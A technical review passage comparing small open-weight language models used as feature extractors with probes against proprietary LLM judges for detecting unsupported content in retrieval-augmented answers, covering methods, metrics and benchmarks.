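# Small open language models as feature extractors for hallucination detection, compared with proprietary LLM judges

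## What is being compared?

Hallucination detection means deciding whether a language model's finished answer contains material the model made up. Many organisations now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents for each question and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. This makes hallucination less common but does not eliminate it. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people check 2,965 such answers from GPT-4, and 406 contained unsupported material. The count for the much smaller Llama-2-7B was 1,832.

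This report compares two ways to check answers for hallucinations automatically. One is to prompt a large proprietary model for a verdict on each answer. The other is to run the answer through a small open model on local hardware and have a simple classifier score it from that model's internal activations. The direct comparisons found so far use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the proprietary judge, so their results may not hold for newer judges.

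### A case from a car manual

In *DelucionQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a system that answers questions from the owner's manual of the 2023 Jeep Gladiator. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was the generator, the model that writes the answers. When asked how to activate the car's Uconnect voice recognition, the system suggested, among other things, saying "Hey UConnect" or "Hey Chrysler", but neither command exists. The system had failed to retrieve the right passage from the manual, and Sadat and colleagues suspect that the generator drew on phrases like "Hey Google" from its training data.

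A *judge* receives the manual passages, the question, the answer, and an instruction to say whether the passages support every part of the answer. It replies yes or no, sometimes with a reason. Using a judge requires writing a prompt but no training.

An *extractor* with a *probe* works on the same three texts but does not generate any text. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a small model reads the passages, question and answer in one go. Software then averages the numbers that a middle layer of the model holds for the words of the answer. A logistic regression, the probe, uses this average to estimate the probability, say 0.8, that something in the answer lacks support. The estimate covers the answer as a whole and does not single out "Hey Chrysler". Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the probe on 15,090 answers that people had already labelled and left the small model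 unchanged.

A *fine-tuned checker* is a small model whose weights have been trained for this one job. Bespoke-MiniCheck takes a document and a single claim and answers yes or no. In an example from the model library Ollama, the document describes students gathering in the school library to study for final exams. The checker answers yes to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and no to the claim that they are on vacation. The code released with *MiniCheck* (Tang, 2024) for a related model also returns a probability with each label, 0.98 for one sample claim and 0.007 for another. To check the Jeep answer this way, someone would first have to split it into single claims. The checker in *LettuceDetect* (2025) avoids that step by marking unsupported words directly, so a correct output would highlight the two invented commands in the Jeep answer.

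One model can fill more than one of these roles. Rathmayr and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, as a judge in one test by prompting it for verdicts, and as an extractor in the other by reading its internal numbers.

### Unsupported and untrue

The passages do not mention the commands in the Jeep answer, and the commands do not work. Only the missing support makes the answer a *contextual hallucination*, which is a statement that the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true. Niu and colleagues applied this rule strictly. If a generator wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data did not include this, their annotators marked a hallucination and added a tag if the detail might be true. They did this because generators often get such details wrong, partly due to outdated knowledge, and because RAG applications usually forbid factual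 content that the documents do not support.

An answer can also be supported by its source but false. If an answer repeats a misprint in the manual, a detector of contextual hallucinations should accept it. A check for support can substitute for a check on facts only if the source is accurate, an assumption that *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) makes explicit.

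An answer can be unsupported because it contradicts the source or because it adds information the source doesn't contain. In the answers that Niu and colleagues collected, added information was much more common than contradiction, especially in question answering. "Hey Chrysler" is an example of added information. Most experiments don't preserve this distinction, because researchers combine the labels into one per answer and count the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a single unsupported sentence. A long reply that is correct except for one invented command therefore gets the same label as a reply that is entirely invented.

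### What a small open model exposes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen2.5 3B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B.

Inside each layer, *attention heads* carry information from token to token. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. If a head gives a word in the manual a weight of 0.3 when processing an answer token, 30% of the information it brings to that token comes from that word. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers and so produces 1,152 sets of weights for every token.

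After the last layer, the model computes *output probabilities*, one for each token that could come next. When the model reads a finished answer, we can look up the probability it gave to each token in the answer. A very low value is a possible warning sign. All of these quantities come from a single *forward pass*, which is one run of the text through the layers. A model that writes a verdict needs another pass for each token after the first.

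"Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Volodichev and colleagues use models as small as 0.6 billion, and Rathmayr and colleagues use models as large as 14 billion. By comparison, Chen and colleagues say that one commercial model in their study, which they could not name for legal reasons, has more than 150 billion. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the parameters, also called weights, for download. *HALoGEN* (2025) distinguishes such models from open-pipeline ones such as OLMo, whose developers publish more than the weights, but the weights are enough for feature extraction. Anyone who has them can inspect every hidden state, while a customer of a proprietary model sees only what its owner chooses to return.

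Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed true and false statements on six topics to two open models of about 7 billion parameters and trained a small neural network on the hidden states. On topics absent from its training, the network classified 71% to 83% of sentences correctly on average, depending on the model. The test measured whether statements were true, not whether a source supported them. Such a classifier, or probe, needs the hidden states of the model being examined, and in November 2023 GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did not even return output probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, therefore had Llama 2 answer the same questions and used its confidence in its own answers to estimate GPT-4's confidence. On 9 of 12 datasets this worked better than asking GPT-4 how confident it was, although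 Llama 2 was never given GPT-4's answers. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to detect whether a source supported a model's output. Volodichev and colleagues cite that work, in its 2024 published version, alongside later studies that use one model's hidden states or attention to detect hallucinations in another model's answers. *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (Belikova, Polev and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separated the two roles, with one model writing the answers and an independent extractor of 7 to 9 billion parameters supplying the features. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier probe on a model other than the generator, which overlooks at least this 2025 paper.

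### Scoring a detector

A probe produces a graded score and a judge often produces a single word, so which looks better can depend on the measure. A hypothetical example with six answers shows how the usual measures behave. Two are hallucinated, so the *base rate* is one third.

| Answer | Correct label | Score | Verdict with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.90 | flag |
| B | supported | 0.80 | flag |
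| C | hallucinated | 0.45 | pass |
| D | supported | 0.30 | pass |
| E | supported | 0.20 | pass |
| F | supported | 0.10 | pass |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random supported one, with ties counting half. Two hallucinated and four supported answers make eight pairs. A outscores all four supported answers and C outscores three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters: halve all six and the AUROC stays put. (Not every "AUC" is an AUROC. The main figure in Shrivastava and colleagues is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where guessing earns the generator's plain accuracy.)

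*F1* needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A and B. Half of its flags are right (precision 0.5) and it catches half of the hallucinated answers (recall 0.5), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.5. At 0.4 it also flags C, which raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, even though the scores are the same. Rathmayr and colleagues fix the threshold at 0.5, while Volodichev and colleagues choose it on separate validation data. Detectors can also rank differently by F1 than by AUROC. On the RAGTruth test answers, the best single probe in *Grounding Probes* had a higher AUROC than the large LettuceDetect checker (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792).

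Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In the table, the detector gets four of six verdicts right with the threshold at 0.5, but a detector that never flags anything would also get four right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of supported answers passed. The detector in the table scores (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625, while the one that never flags anything scores 0.5.

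When unsupported claims are rare, a detector can have good balanced accuracy even though most of its flags are wrong. The 4-billion-parameter checker in *HalluGuard* (2025) caught 77.7% of the unsupported claims in a RAGTruth subset and passed 90.7% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. But only about 8% of the claims were unsupported. The published counts (984 caught, 282 missed and 13,649 correctly passed) imply about 1,400 false alarms, so roughly three in five flags were wrong and F1 is about 0.54.

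For a bare yes/no verdict, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number. Suppose a judge flags a share *t* of hallucinated answers and passes a share *s* of supported ones. Draw one answer of each kind. The judge ranks the pair correctly with probability *ts*, when it flags the hallucinated answer and passes the supported one. It ties them when it flags both, with probability *t*(1 − *s*), or passes both, with probability (1 − *t*)*s*. Counting ties as half:

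AUROC = *ts* + ½[*t*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*)*s*] = (*t* + *s*)/2

In the table, *t* is 1/2 and *s* is 3/4, which gives the verdicts an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.875 for the graded scores behind them. The AUROC is lower because converting the scores to verdicts discards part of the ranking of the answers. A judge's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the judge returned a graded score or only a verdict.

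*Calibration* is how well scores work as probabilities. If they work well, about 80% of the answers that score near 0.8 are hallucinated. Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gaps between mean score and actual hallucination rate, weighted by group size. If the table is split at 0.5, the upper group has a mean score of 0.85 and an actual rate of 0.50, and the lower group has 0.26 and 0.25, so the weighted error is 0.125. Six answers are far too few for a real estimate. A low error also does not prove that a detector is useful, because one that gave every answer a score of 1/3 would have perfect calibration here and an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration can also worsen when the base rate changes. The probes in *Grounding Probes* had errors of 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set, where 34.9% of answers were hallucinated, but up to 0.121 on single tasks.

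### The test sets

Six collections supply most of the evidence, and they differ in where their labels come from. RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers from six generators. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, with a third review where they differed considerably. TRIVIA+, from Chen and colleagues, contains 3,224 answers from three generators, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Trained annotators labelled each sentence of the answers, with up to six votes per sentence. LLM-AggreFact, the MiniCheck project's benchmark, combines 11 existing datasets with human annotations.

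*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) collected 100,000 examples from 12 sources, including the Jeep questions and a television manual, and used GPT-4 to label them. On the Jeep test questions, GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 93% of answers.

Most labels in *HaluEval* (2023) are based on how the text was produced. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated samples, and people annotated only a separate set of ordinary ChatGPT responses. *Lynx* (2024) introduced HaluBench, which has 15,000 samples. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* lists HaluBench's parts as HaluEval, RAGTruth and four question-answering sets covering finance, medicine and general reading, so some of its labels come from annotators and others from deliberate changes to correct answers.

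## How does a small model's reading of an answer become a score?

The extractor processes the source, question and answer in a single forward pass and produces numbers for every answer token. Software pools these numbers into a fixed-length list, usually compresses it, and passes it to a classifier. Published methods differ mainly in which numbers they collect and how they stop the classifier from memorising its training answers.

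### One pass over the text

The source has to come before the answer in the joined text, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Rathmayr and colleagues' detector, the Grounding Probe, puts the retrieved passages first, followed by the question, the marker "Response:" and the answer. Volodichev and colleagues instead used the chat format for each of their Qwen3 models.

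Truncating a long input can remove the answer or the evidence needed to check it. Rathmayr and colleagues truncated inputs to 4,096 tokens by cutting from the right, which removes the answer before any of the source. No RAGTruth test input was long enough for this to matter, but one containing a car manual easily could be. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, cut each source to 1,200 characters during training, so any evidence after that point never reached their extractors. Volodichev and colleagues did not truncate their inputs.

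During the forward pass, the extractor receives the answer's actual next token at every position, even if it would have predicted a different one. This is called *teacher forcing*. The source tokens come before the answer, so their hidden states do not depend on it and are the same whether the answer is faithful or invented. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore keep only the hidden states of the answer tokens.

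Each token in an answer produces one hidden state per layer, but a logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every answer, so detectors pool the hidden states into a summary of fixed size. The Grounding Probe's average gives every answer token equal weight, so an invented command of four tokens makes up 2% of the mean in a 200-token answer. Volodichev and colleagues also compute the standard deviation, minimum and maximum of many of their features, where a few odd tokens can stand out more. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a version of the MIND detector that joins the mean to the last token's hidden state and feeds both to a small neural network.

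### What the features measure

The simplest feature is a *pooled hidden state*, which combines one layer's hidden states across the answer. Its individual entries have no known meaning. Training the probe means searching for a weighted sum of these entries that tends to be higher for hallucinated answers than for supported ones.

The *lookback ratio* comes from attention weights and is easier to interpret. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, defined it for each attention head and each answer token. Let *S* be the share of attention that goes to the *N* source tokens, and *A* the share that goes to the *n* answer tokens written so far. The ratio compares the average weight per token on the two sides:

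lookback ratio = (*S*/*N*) / (*S*/*N* + *A*/*n*)

If the source has 100 tokens, the answer so far has 20, and a head puts 80% of its attention on the source and 20% on the answer, the average attention per token is 0.008 for the source and 0.01 for the answer. The ratio is then 0.008/0.018, or about 0.44. If the split is 40% to 60%, the averages are 0.004 and 0.03, and the ratio falls to 0.004/0.034, or about 0.12. Even attention across all tokens always gives a ratio of 0.5, and in this example it would put 83% of the attention on the source. The first ratio is below 0.5 because the source received slightly less than that, at 80%.

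Implementations differ in small ways. *LEMON* (2026) takes the weights for an answer token from the position before it, where a generator would predict it, while Volodichev and colleagues use the token's own position and count everything before the answer as source, including the question. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, print the ratio with the answer's average in the numerator, which reverses the meaning of a high value. A classifier can be trained on any of these versions, but a probe fitted on one will give unreliable scores on another.

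Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each answer token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of the answer and fitted a logistic regression to the averages, using answers that the same model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. On stretches that were either fully supported or fully hallucinated, the AUROC was 0.912 for question answering and 0.888 for summaries. Hidden states from the 28th of the model's 32 layers scored 0.914 and 0.833. With fixed chunks of eight tokens, hidden states were clearly ahead on the task they were trained on (0.973 against 0.871 for question answering), but not when tested on a different task.

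In some heads, the classifier learned to treat a low lookback ratio, which means more attention to the answer itself, as a sign of supported text rather than a warning. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep an answer consistent with its earlier text. Both kinds of head were useful. When a classifier trained on question answering was tested on summaries, using all heads gave an AUROC of 0.853, and using the 100 with the largest coefficients in magnitude gave 0.828. Using only the 100 most positive heads gave 0.754, and using only the 100 most negative gave 0.744.

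*Attention entropy* captures how a head distributes attention within the source, which the lookback ratio doesn't measure. For weights *p* it is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and log *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. Dividing by log *n* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first head above spreads its 0.8 evenly over the source and its 0.2 evenly over the answer, its normalised entropy is almost 1. If it puts the 0.8 on a single source token instead, the entropy drops to 0.23, while the lookback ratio is still 0.44. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses a related measure, each head's divergence from perfectly even attention, averaged over the answer.

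Researchers disagree about whether diffuse or concentrated attention indicates hallucination. Singh and colleagues describe attention as spread broadly over the source when an answer is faithful and concentrated on a few tokens when it is hallucinated. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where higher entropy at the last token indicated hallucination on HaluEval questions with an AUROC of 0.941. That figure may partly reflect answer length, which Volodichev and colleagues found reaches 0.970 by itself on HaluEval answers of this kind. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model family, with hallucinated answers showing more diffuse attention in most heads of its LLaMA and Mistral models but not in its other models. Letting a classifier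 learn the direction for each head is therefore safer than fixing a rule in advance.

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, typically the first token of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks across models and inputs, even in small models, and *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that several of the first tokens often act as sinks. A token's *sink score* in one head is the average attention weight it receives from later tokens. If three later tokens give it weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its score is 0.6. Binkowski and colleagues keep the few highest scores in each head, without recording which tokens they belong to, and fit a logistic regression on these scores.

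The highest-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt. From the third highest onwards, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the answer, and Binkowski and colleagues found these lower-ranked sinks important for detection. They suggest that hallucination is associated with a shift from attention spread over the input to attention concentrated on a few tokens, though they say their evidence does not establish a cause. They measured sinks in the model that wrote the answers, so their results alone do not show that sinks in a separate extractor work equally well.

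The last family is *output probabilities*. They are usually summarized as *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the extractor gives to the answer's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 have a perplexity of about 6.1, mostly because of the third. *HALT* (2026) runs a finished answer through a model and records the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position, then calculates features such as the actual token's rank and how evenly the model's probability is spread over the alternatives. All of these features measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is supported. For example, an extractor could well give "Hey Chrysler" a high probability because it follows the familiar pattern of "Hey Google".

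Volodichev and colleagues compared the families using the same models, data and classifier. They reduced hidden states and sink scores to 64 numbers each and chose small sets of attention and output-probability features by a search on TRIVIA+. The AUROCs with Qwen3-8B were:

| Features | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 attention features from selected heads | 0.856 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
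| 9 output-probability features | 0.765 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| 64 hidden-state components | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| 64 sink components from all heads | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Hidden-state and sink components together | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |

Output probabilities were the weakest family of features on RAGTruth and did much worse than hidden states on all three datasets. Sink scores did about as well as hidden states or better, and combining the two helped on two of the datasets, but the gains were small. In tests on F1 across all four model sizes, adding sink scores to hidden states made a statistically significant difference only on HaluBench with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

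The seven attention features come from *induction heads*, which help a model copy text by attending to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The search started from 22 candidates and dropped every version of the lookback ratio, keeping measures of how concentrated the attention was and how much went to the first token. Chuang and colleagues used the ratio from every head separately, while the search averaged it over at most 32 heads, so the two results don't contradict each other.

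### Attention statistics without the attention matrix

For each head, the attention weights form a matrix with one row and one column per token. Storing these matrices for a single 32-head layer takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 64 gigabytes at 32,000. Ordinary inference avoids storing them by using FlashAttention, which works through each matrix in small blocks and keeps only the head's final output, so the weights that a detector needs are never all in memory at once.

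Volodichev and colleagues compute the detector's statistics while FlashAttention processes the blocks. A head gives each visible token a score *s*, and the token's weight is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all visible tokens. That sum is unknown until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running total. To avoid overflow, it divides each term by the largest e^*s* seen so far and rescales the total whenever a larger one appears. To get the share of attention on the source, the researchers add a second running total that includes only source tokens and rescale it in the same way.

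A four-token example shows that this gives the exact answer. Two source tokens have e^*s* values of 4 and 4, and two answer tokens have 8 and 4. The first block holds the source tokens. Its largest value is 4, so the source total and the overall total are both 4/4 + 4/4 = 2. The second block raises the largest value to 8, so both totals are halved to 1. The answer tokens then add 8/8 + 4/8 = 1.5 to the overall total, making it 2.5, while the source total stays at 1. The source share is 1/2.5 = 0.4, the same as (4 + 4)/20 from the full list. The lookback ratio can be computed from this share and the token counts.

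Entropy can be computed the same way. Since log *p* equals *s* minus the logarithm of the full sum, the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, equals that logarithm minus Σ *ps*, and Σ *ps* needs only one more running total. Weights at known positions, such as a token's weight on itself or on the first token of the text, need a few extra lookups after the pass.

Sink scores are harder to compute because they add up a column of the matrix, and each entry in that column has to be divided by the sum of its own row. Volodichev and colleagues therefore save every row's sum during the first pass, then go over the scores a second time to add up the columns. None of these shortcuts work for some published features. MTopDiv, for example, treats the attention weights as a graph and finds its minimum spanning tree, and this implementation still has to store the weights to compute it.

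The method saves a lot of memory because the detector keeps only a few numbers per answer token. For Qwen3-8B, it keeps five numbers for each of 1,152 heads, which take 22.5 kilobytes per token. On an input of about 7,200 tokens, including a 785-token answer, the method needed 23 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for a version that built the attention weights one layer at a time. Its results are also more precise, because the usual approach rounds every weight to 16 bits before adding them up. The method added 16% to the time of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and less on longer inputs.

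Binkowski and colleagues average a token's sink score over all later tokens, including those in the source. Volodichev and colleagues take a shortcut that changes the feature, averaging over answer tokens only. They have not tested which version detects hallucinations better.

### The Grounding Probe

The Grounding Probe uses only pooled hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues take the mean hidden state *h* of the answer tokens at one layer and turn it into a probability in three steps:

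*z* = (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*

*x* = *W*ᵀ*z*

*P*(hallucinated) = sigmoid(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The first line standardises each entry, using its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the training answers. Without this step, the penalty on large weights during training would affect entries on different scales unequally. The second line applies principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 2,048 to 5,120 entries with the 512 combinations of them that vary most across the training answers. The third applies logistic regression with weights *w* and intercept *b*, where sigmoid(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) turns any number into a probability.

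Once training is over, the three steps collapse into one. Each of them only multiplies by fixed numbers or adds fixed numbers before the sigmoid, so substituting the first two lines into the third gives

*P*(hallucinated) = sigmoid(*v* · *h* + *c*), with *v* = (*Ww*)/*σ* and *c* = *b* − *v* · *μ*

The division by *σ* is entry by entry. For example, suppose the hidden state is *h* = (3, 10), with *μ* = (1, 6) and *σ* = (2, 4), so *z* = (1, 1). A single component *W* = (0.6, 0.8) then gives *x* = 1.4. If *w* = 2 and *b* = −1, the value inside the sigmoid is 2 × 1.4 − 1 = 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The shortcut has *v* = (0.6, 0.4) and *c* = −4, and it gives the same value, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 1.8. With Qwen2.5 3B, scoring an answer after the forward pass takes one dot product of 2,048 numbers.

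A plain list of weights could therefore produce the same scores as the projection. The projection matters during training, where it leaves 513 adjustable numbers instead of 2,049 for Qwen2.5 3B or 5,121 for Qwen2.5 14B. With only 15,090 training answers, this makes a considerable difference, as the AUROCs from the paper's ablations show. The first four rows come from cross-validation on 5,000 training answers and the last two from the RAGTruth test set, so they are comparable only within each group.

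| Variant | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over answer, chosen layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Mean over answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last answer token, best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token before the answer, best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Test set: all entries, default penalty | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
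| Test set: 512 components, default penalty | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

The pooling method mattered most. Averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.100 to 0.123 higher than using the second-last token, when each used its best layer. Using the last token before the answer scored close to chance, as expected, because the extractor has not yet read the answer.

The choice of layer made a difference of 0.054 to 0.078. The best layers were near the middle of each model. In Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, the best was 15 layers from the end. But Rathmayr and colleagues searched only the upper half of each model, and the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was the lowest one they tried, so an even lower layer might do better.

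The last two rows show that a probe using all entries ranked its own training answers almost perfectly (AUROC up to 0.9995) but did much worse on new ones. Among the Qwen models, it did worse as the hidden states got longer. Projecting to 512 components reduced the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. Using 256 or 1,024 components instead changed the test AUROC by at most 0.007. The researchers chose 512 by looking at test results, but because these differences are so small, that choice could have inflated the score only slightly.

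A well-chosen penalty on large weights can replace the projection and does slightly better. Logistic regression normally includes such a penalty, and the rows above use its default strength. Rathmayr and colleagues also tried 11 strengths and chose among them using only training data. The probe with all entries then reached 0.886 to 0.900 on the test set, 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the projected version, depending on the model. They kept the projection because it needs no tuning and because they had decided beforehand to switch only for a gain above 0.015.

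The training labels also made a difference. The researchers fitted other probes on far more data, 428,619 question-answering samples for the Qwen models and 100,000 for Llama. These samples had no source text, and their labels recorded whether the answer was correct. The resulting probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on the RAGTruth test set. They also differed in other ways, including their layer, numerical precision and lack of a projection. The gap is smaller against the unprojected probes in the table, but those probes, trained on the smaller set with matching labels, still scored 0.080–0.208 higher.

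A fitted probe must be used with the same extractor, layer, text format and numerical precision as in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted a probe at one precision and ran the extractor at another, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Anyone who compresses the extractor to save memory should therefore refit the probe.

### A tabular model as the classifier

Belikova and colleagues designed their method for organisations that can label a few hundred answers rather than 15,000. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as extractors and tested two kinds of features. For hidden states, they used the mean, the maximum and the last token's state from a middle layer. For attention, they averaged each head's lookback ratio over the whole answer, whereas Chuang and colleagues had averaged it over shorter stretches.

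They then reduced each kind of feature to 30 components. As an alternative for the lookback ratios, they skipped the reduction and used only middle layers, aiming for 500 ratios, the most their main classifier could take. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they kept layers 5 to 21, which gave 476 ratios (17 layers with 28 heads each).

That classifier was TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it once on about 100 million artificial tables, each with some labels hidden for the network to predict. A user gives it labelled and new rows together, and it predicts the missing labels in one forward pass without changing its weights. Here, each row is an answer and the columns are its features. That version was designed for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5*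 (2026) raises the limits to a million rows and 6,000 columns, so all 784 lookback ratios from Qwen2.5-7B would now fit without selection.

The choice of classifier made only a modest difference. Averaged over the three datasets, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.783, logistic regression had 0.773, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 0.765. A more conventional probe that learns how much weight to give each answer token scored 0.746.

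Compression had mixed effects. Belikova and colleagues write that PCA often improves lookback features. With TabPFN, it raised the AUROC from 0.666 to 0.697 on questions about electronics manuals but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.768 on RAGTruth. UMAP, which can also capture curved patterns, mostly did worse than PCA. With so few labels, it seems wise to compare the compressed and uncompressed versions on held-out answers from the intended use before choosing one.

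### Eighteen signals in an ensemble

By contrast, Singh and colleagues ran seven extractors with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and calculated eighteen signals for each answer. Some signals draw on the *feed-forward block*, the part of each layer that transforms every token separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens. Another uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict from there.

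| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the hidden state at each layer |
| 2 | Attention to the source, for each head |
| 3 | Attention entropy, for each head |
| 4 | Size of the feed-forward output at each layer |
| 5 | Logit-lens predictions at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth |
| 6 | Perplexity, capped at 100 |
| 7 | Product, difference and ratio of signals 2 and 4 |
| 8 | 1 minus the score of HHEM-2.1, a separate fine-tuned checker |
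| 9 and 10 | Length of the answer relative to the source, and word overlap between them |
| 11 and 12 | Averages of signals 1 and 2 over seven neighbouring layers |
| 13 | Slope of the prediction scores over the last eight layers |
| 14 | Attention to the source divided by attention entropy, over the same seven layers |
| 15 | Slope of signal 1 from the first layer to the last |
| 16 to 18 | Minimum, variance and slope of attention to the source along the answer |

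For Qwen2.5-7B, the eighteen signals amount to 1,647 numbers. Four classifiers each turn these numbers into a probability. One is a logistic regression, and the other three combine decision trees. A second logistic regression then combines the four probabilities, which is called *stacking*. A final step calibrates the combined probability on validation data, with separate adjustments for different kinds of text. Singh and colleagues trained one such ensemble on 72,135 samples from five datasets and another on 10,563 RAGTruth answers alone.

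Signal 8 makes it harder to tell what the extractor's activations contribute, because it comes from HHEM-2.1, a complete hallucination detector from the company Vectara that needs its own pass over the text. Singh and colleagues point out that signals 2 and 3 account for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the tree-based classifiers. But those two signals also supply 1,568 of the 1,647 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, or 95%, so a large share is expected. The 88% figure does not show how well the ensemble would work without HHEM-2.1.

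The researchers also built a single score from signal 2 by giving more weight to heads that separated supported from hallucinated answers in the training data. On validation data, its AUROC was 0.43 to 0.52 higher than that of the plain average over heads. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the plain average scored at most 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. But the weighted score can also reverse its direction, which would turn an AUROC of 0.25 into 0.75. Much of the gain may come from learning the right direction, which would fit the conflicting signs that Chuang and colleagues found among heads.

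The larger feature set has not produced better published results than the Grounding Probe. The ensembles trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.814 to 0.837 with their best settings, while the Grounding Probe's single dot product scored 0.879 to 0.894. The comparison is loose because Singh and colleagues tested on answers set aside from RAGTruth's training portion, while Rathmayr and colleagues used its official test set. The 1,200-character limit on sources may also have lowered the ensembles' scores. Still, anyone building a first detector has good reason to start with mean hidden states and a well-regularised logistic regression, and to add attention features only if they improve results on held-out answers.

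## Do small extractors match large judges?

Small extractors have beaten GPT-4o when researchers simply asked it for a verdict, but have mostly lost to it when it checked answers one statement at a time. On RAGTruth, they performed about as well as GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller proprietary model from 2026. No direct comparison found so far tests an extractor against a full-size proprietary model from 2025 or 2026, or against one that reasons at length before giving its verdict. The Grounding Probe scored highly, but Rathmayr and colleagues compared it with fine-tuned checkers and prompted versions of the same small models, not with a proprietary judge.

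### GPT-4o, prompted in two ways

Belikova and colleagues tested their extractors on three question-answering sets. EManual covers consumer electronics, and ExpertQA has questions that require specialist knowledge. Both belong to RAGBench, which GPT-4 labelled. The third is the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which has human labels. They trained on 50 to 1,000 labelled answers from each RAGBench set and 50 to 500 from RAGTruth, kept a fifth of them for validation, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

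They used GPT-4o as a judge in two ways. One was a plain "zero-shot" prompt, meaning an instruction with no solved examples. The other was the faithfulness measure from RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, which works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the question and the answer, and rewrites the answer as a list of short statements that make sense on their own.
2. GPT-4o receives the source and the list, and decides for each statement whether the source supports it, giving a brief reason.
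3. Software divides the number of supported statements by the total.

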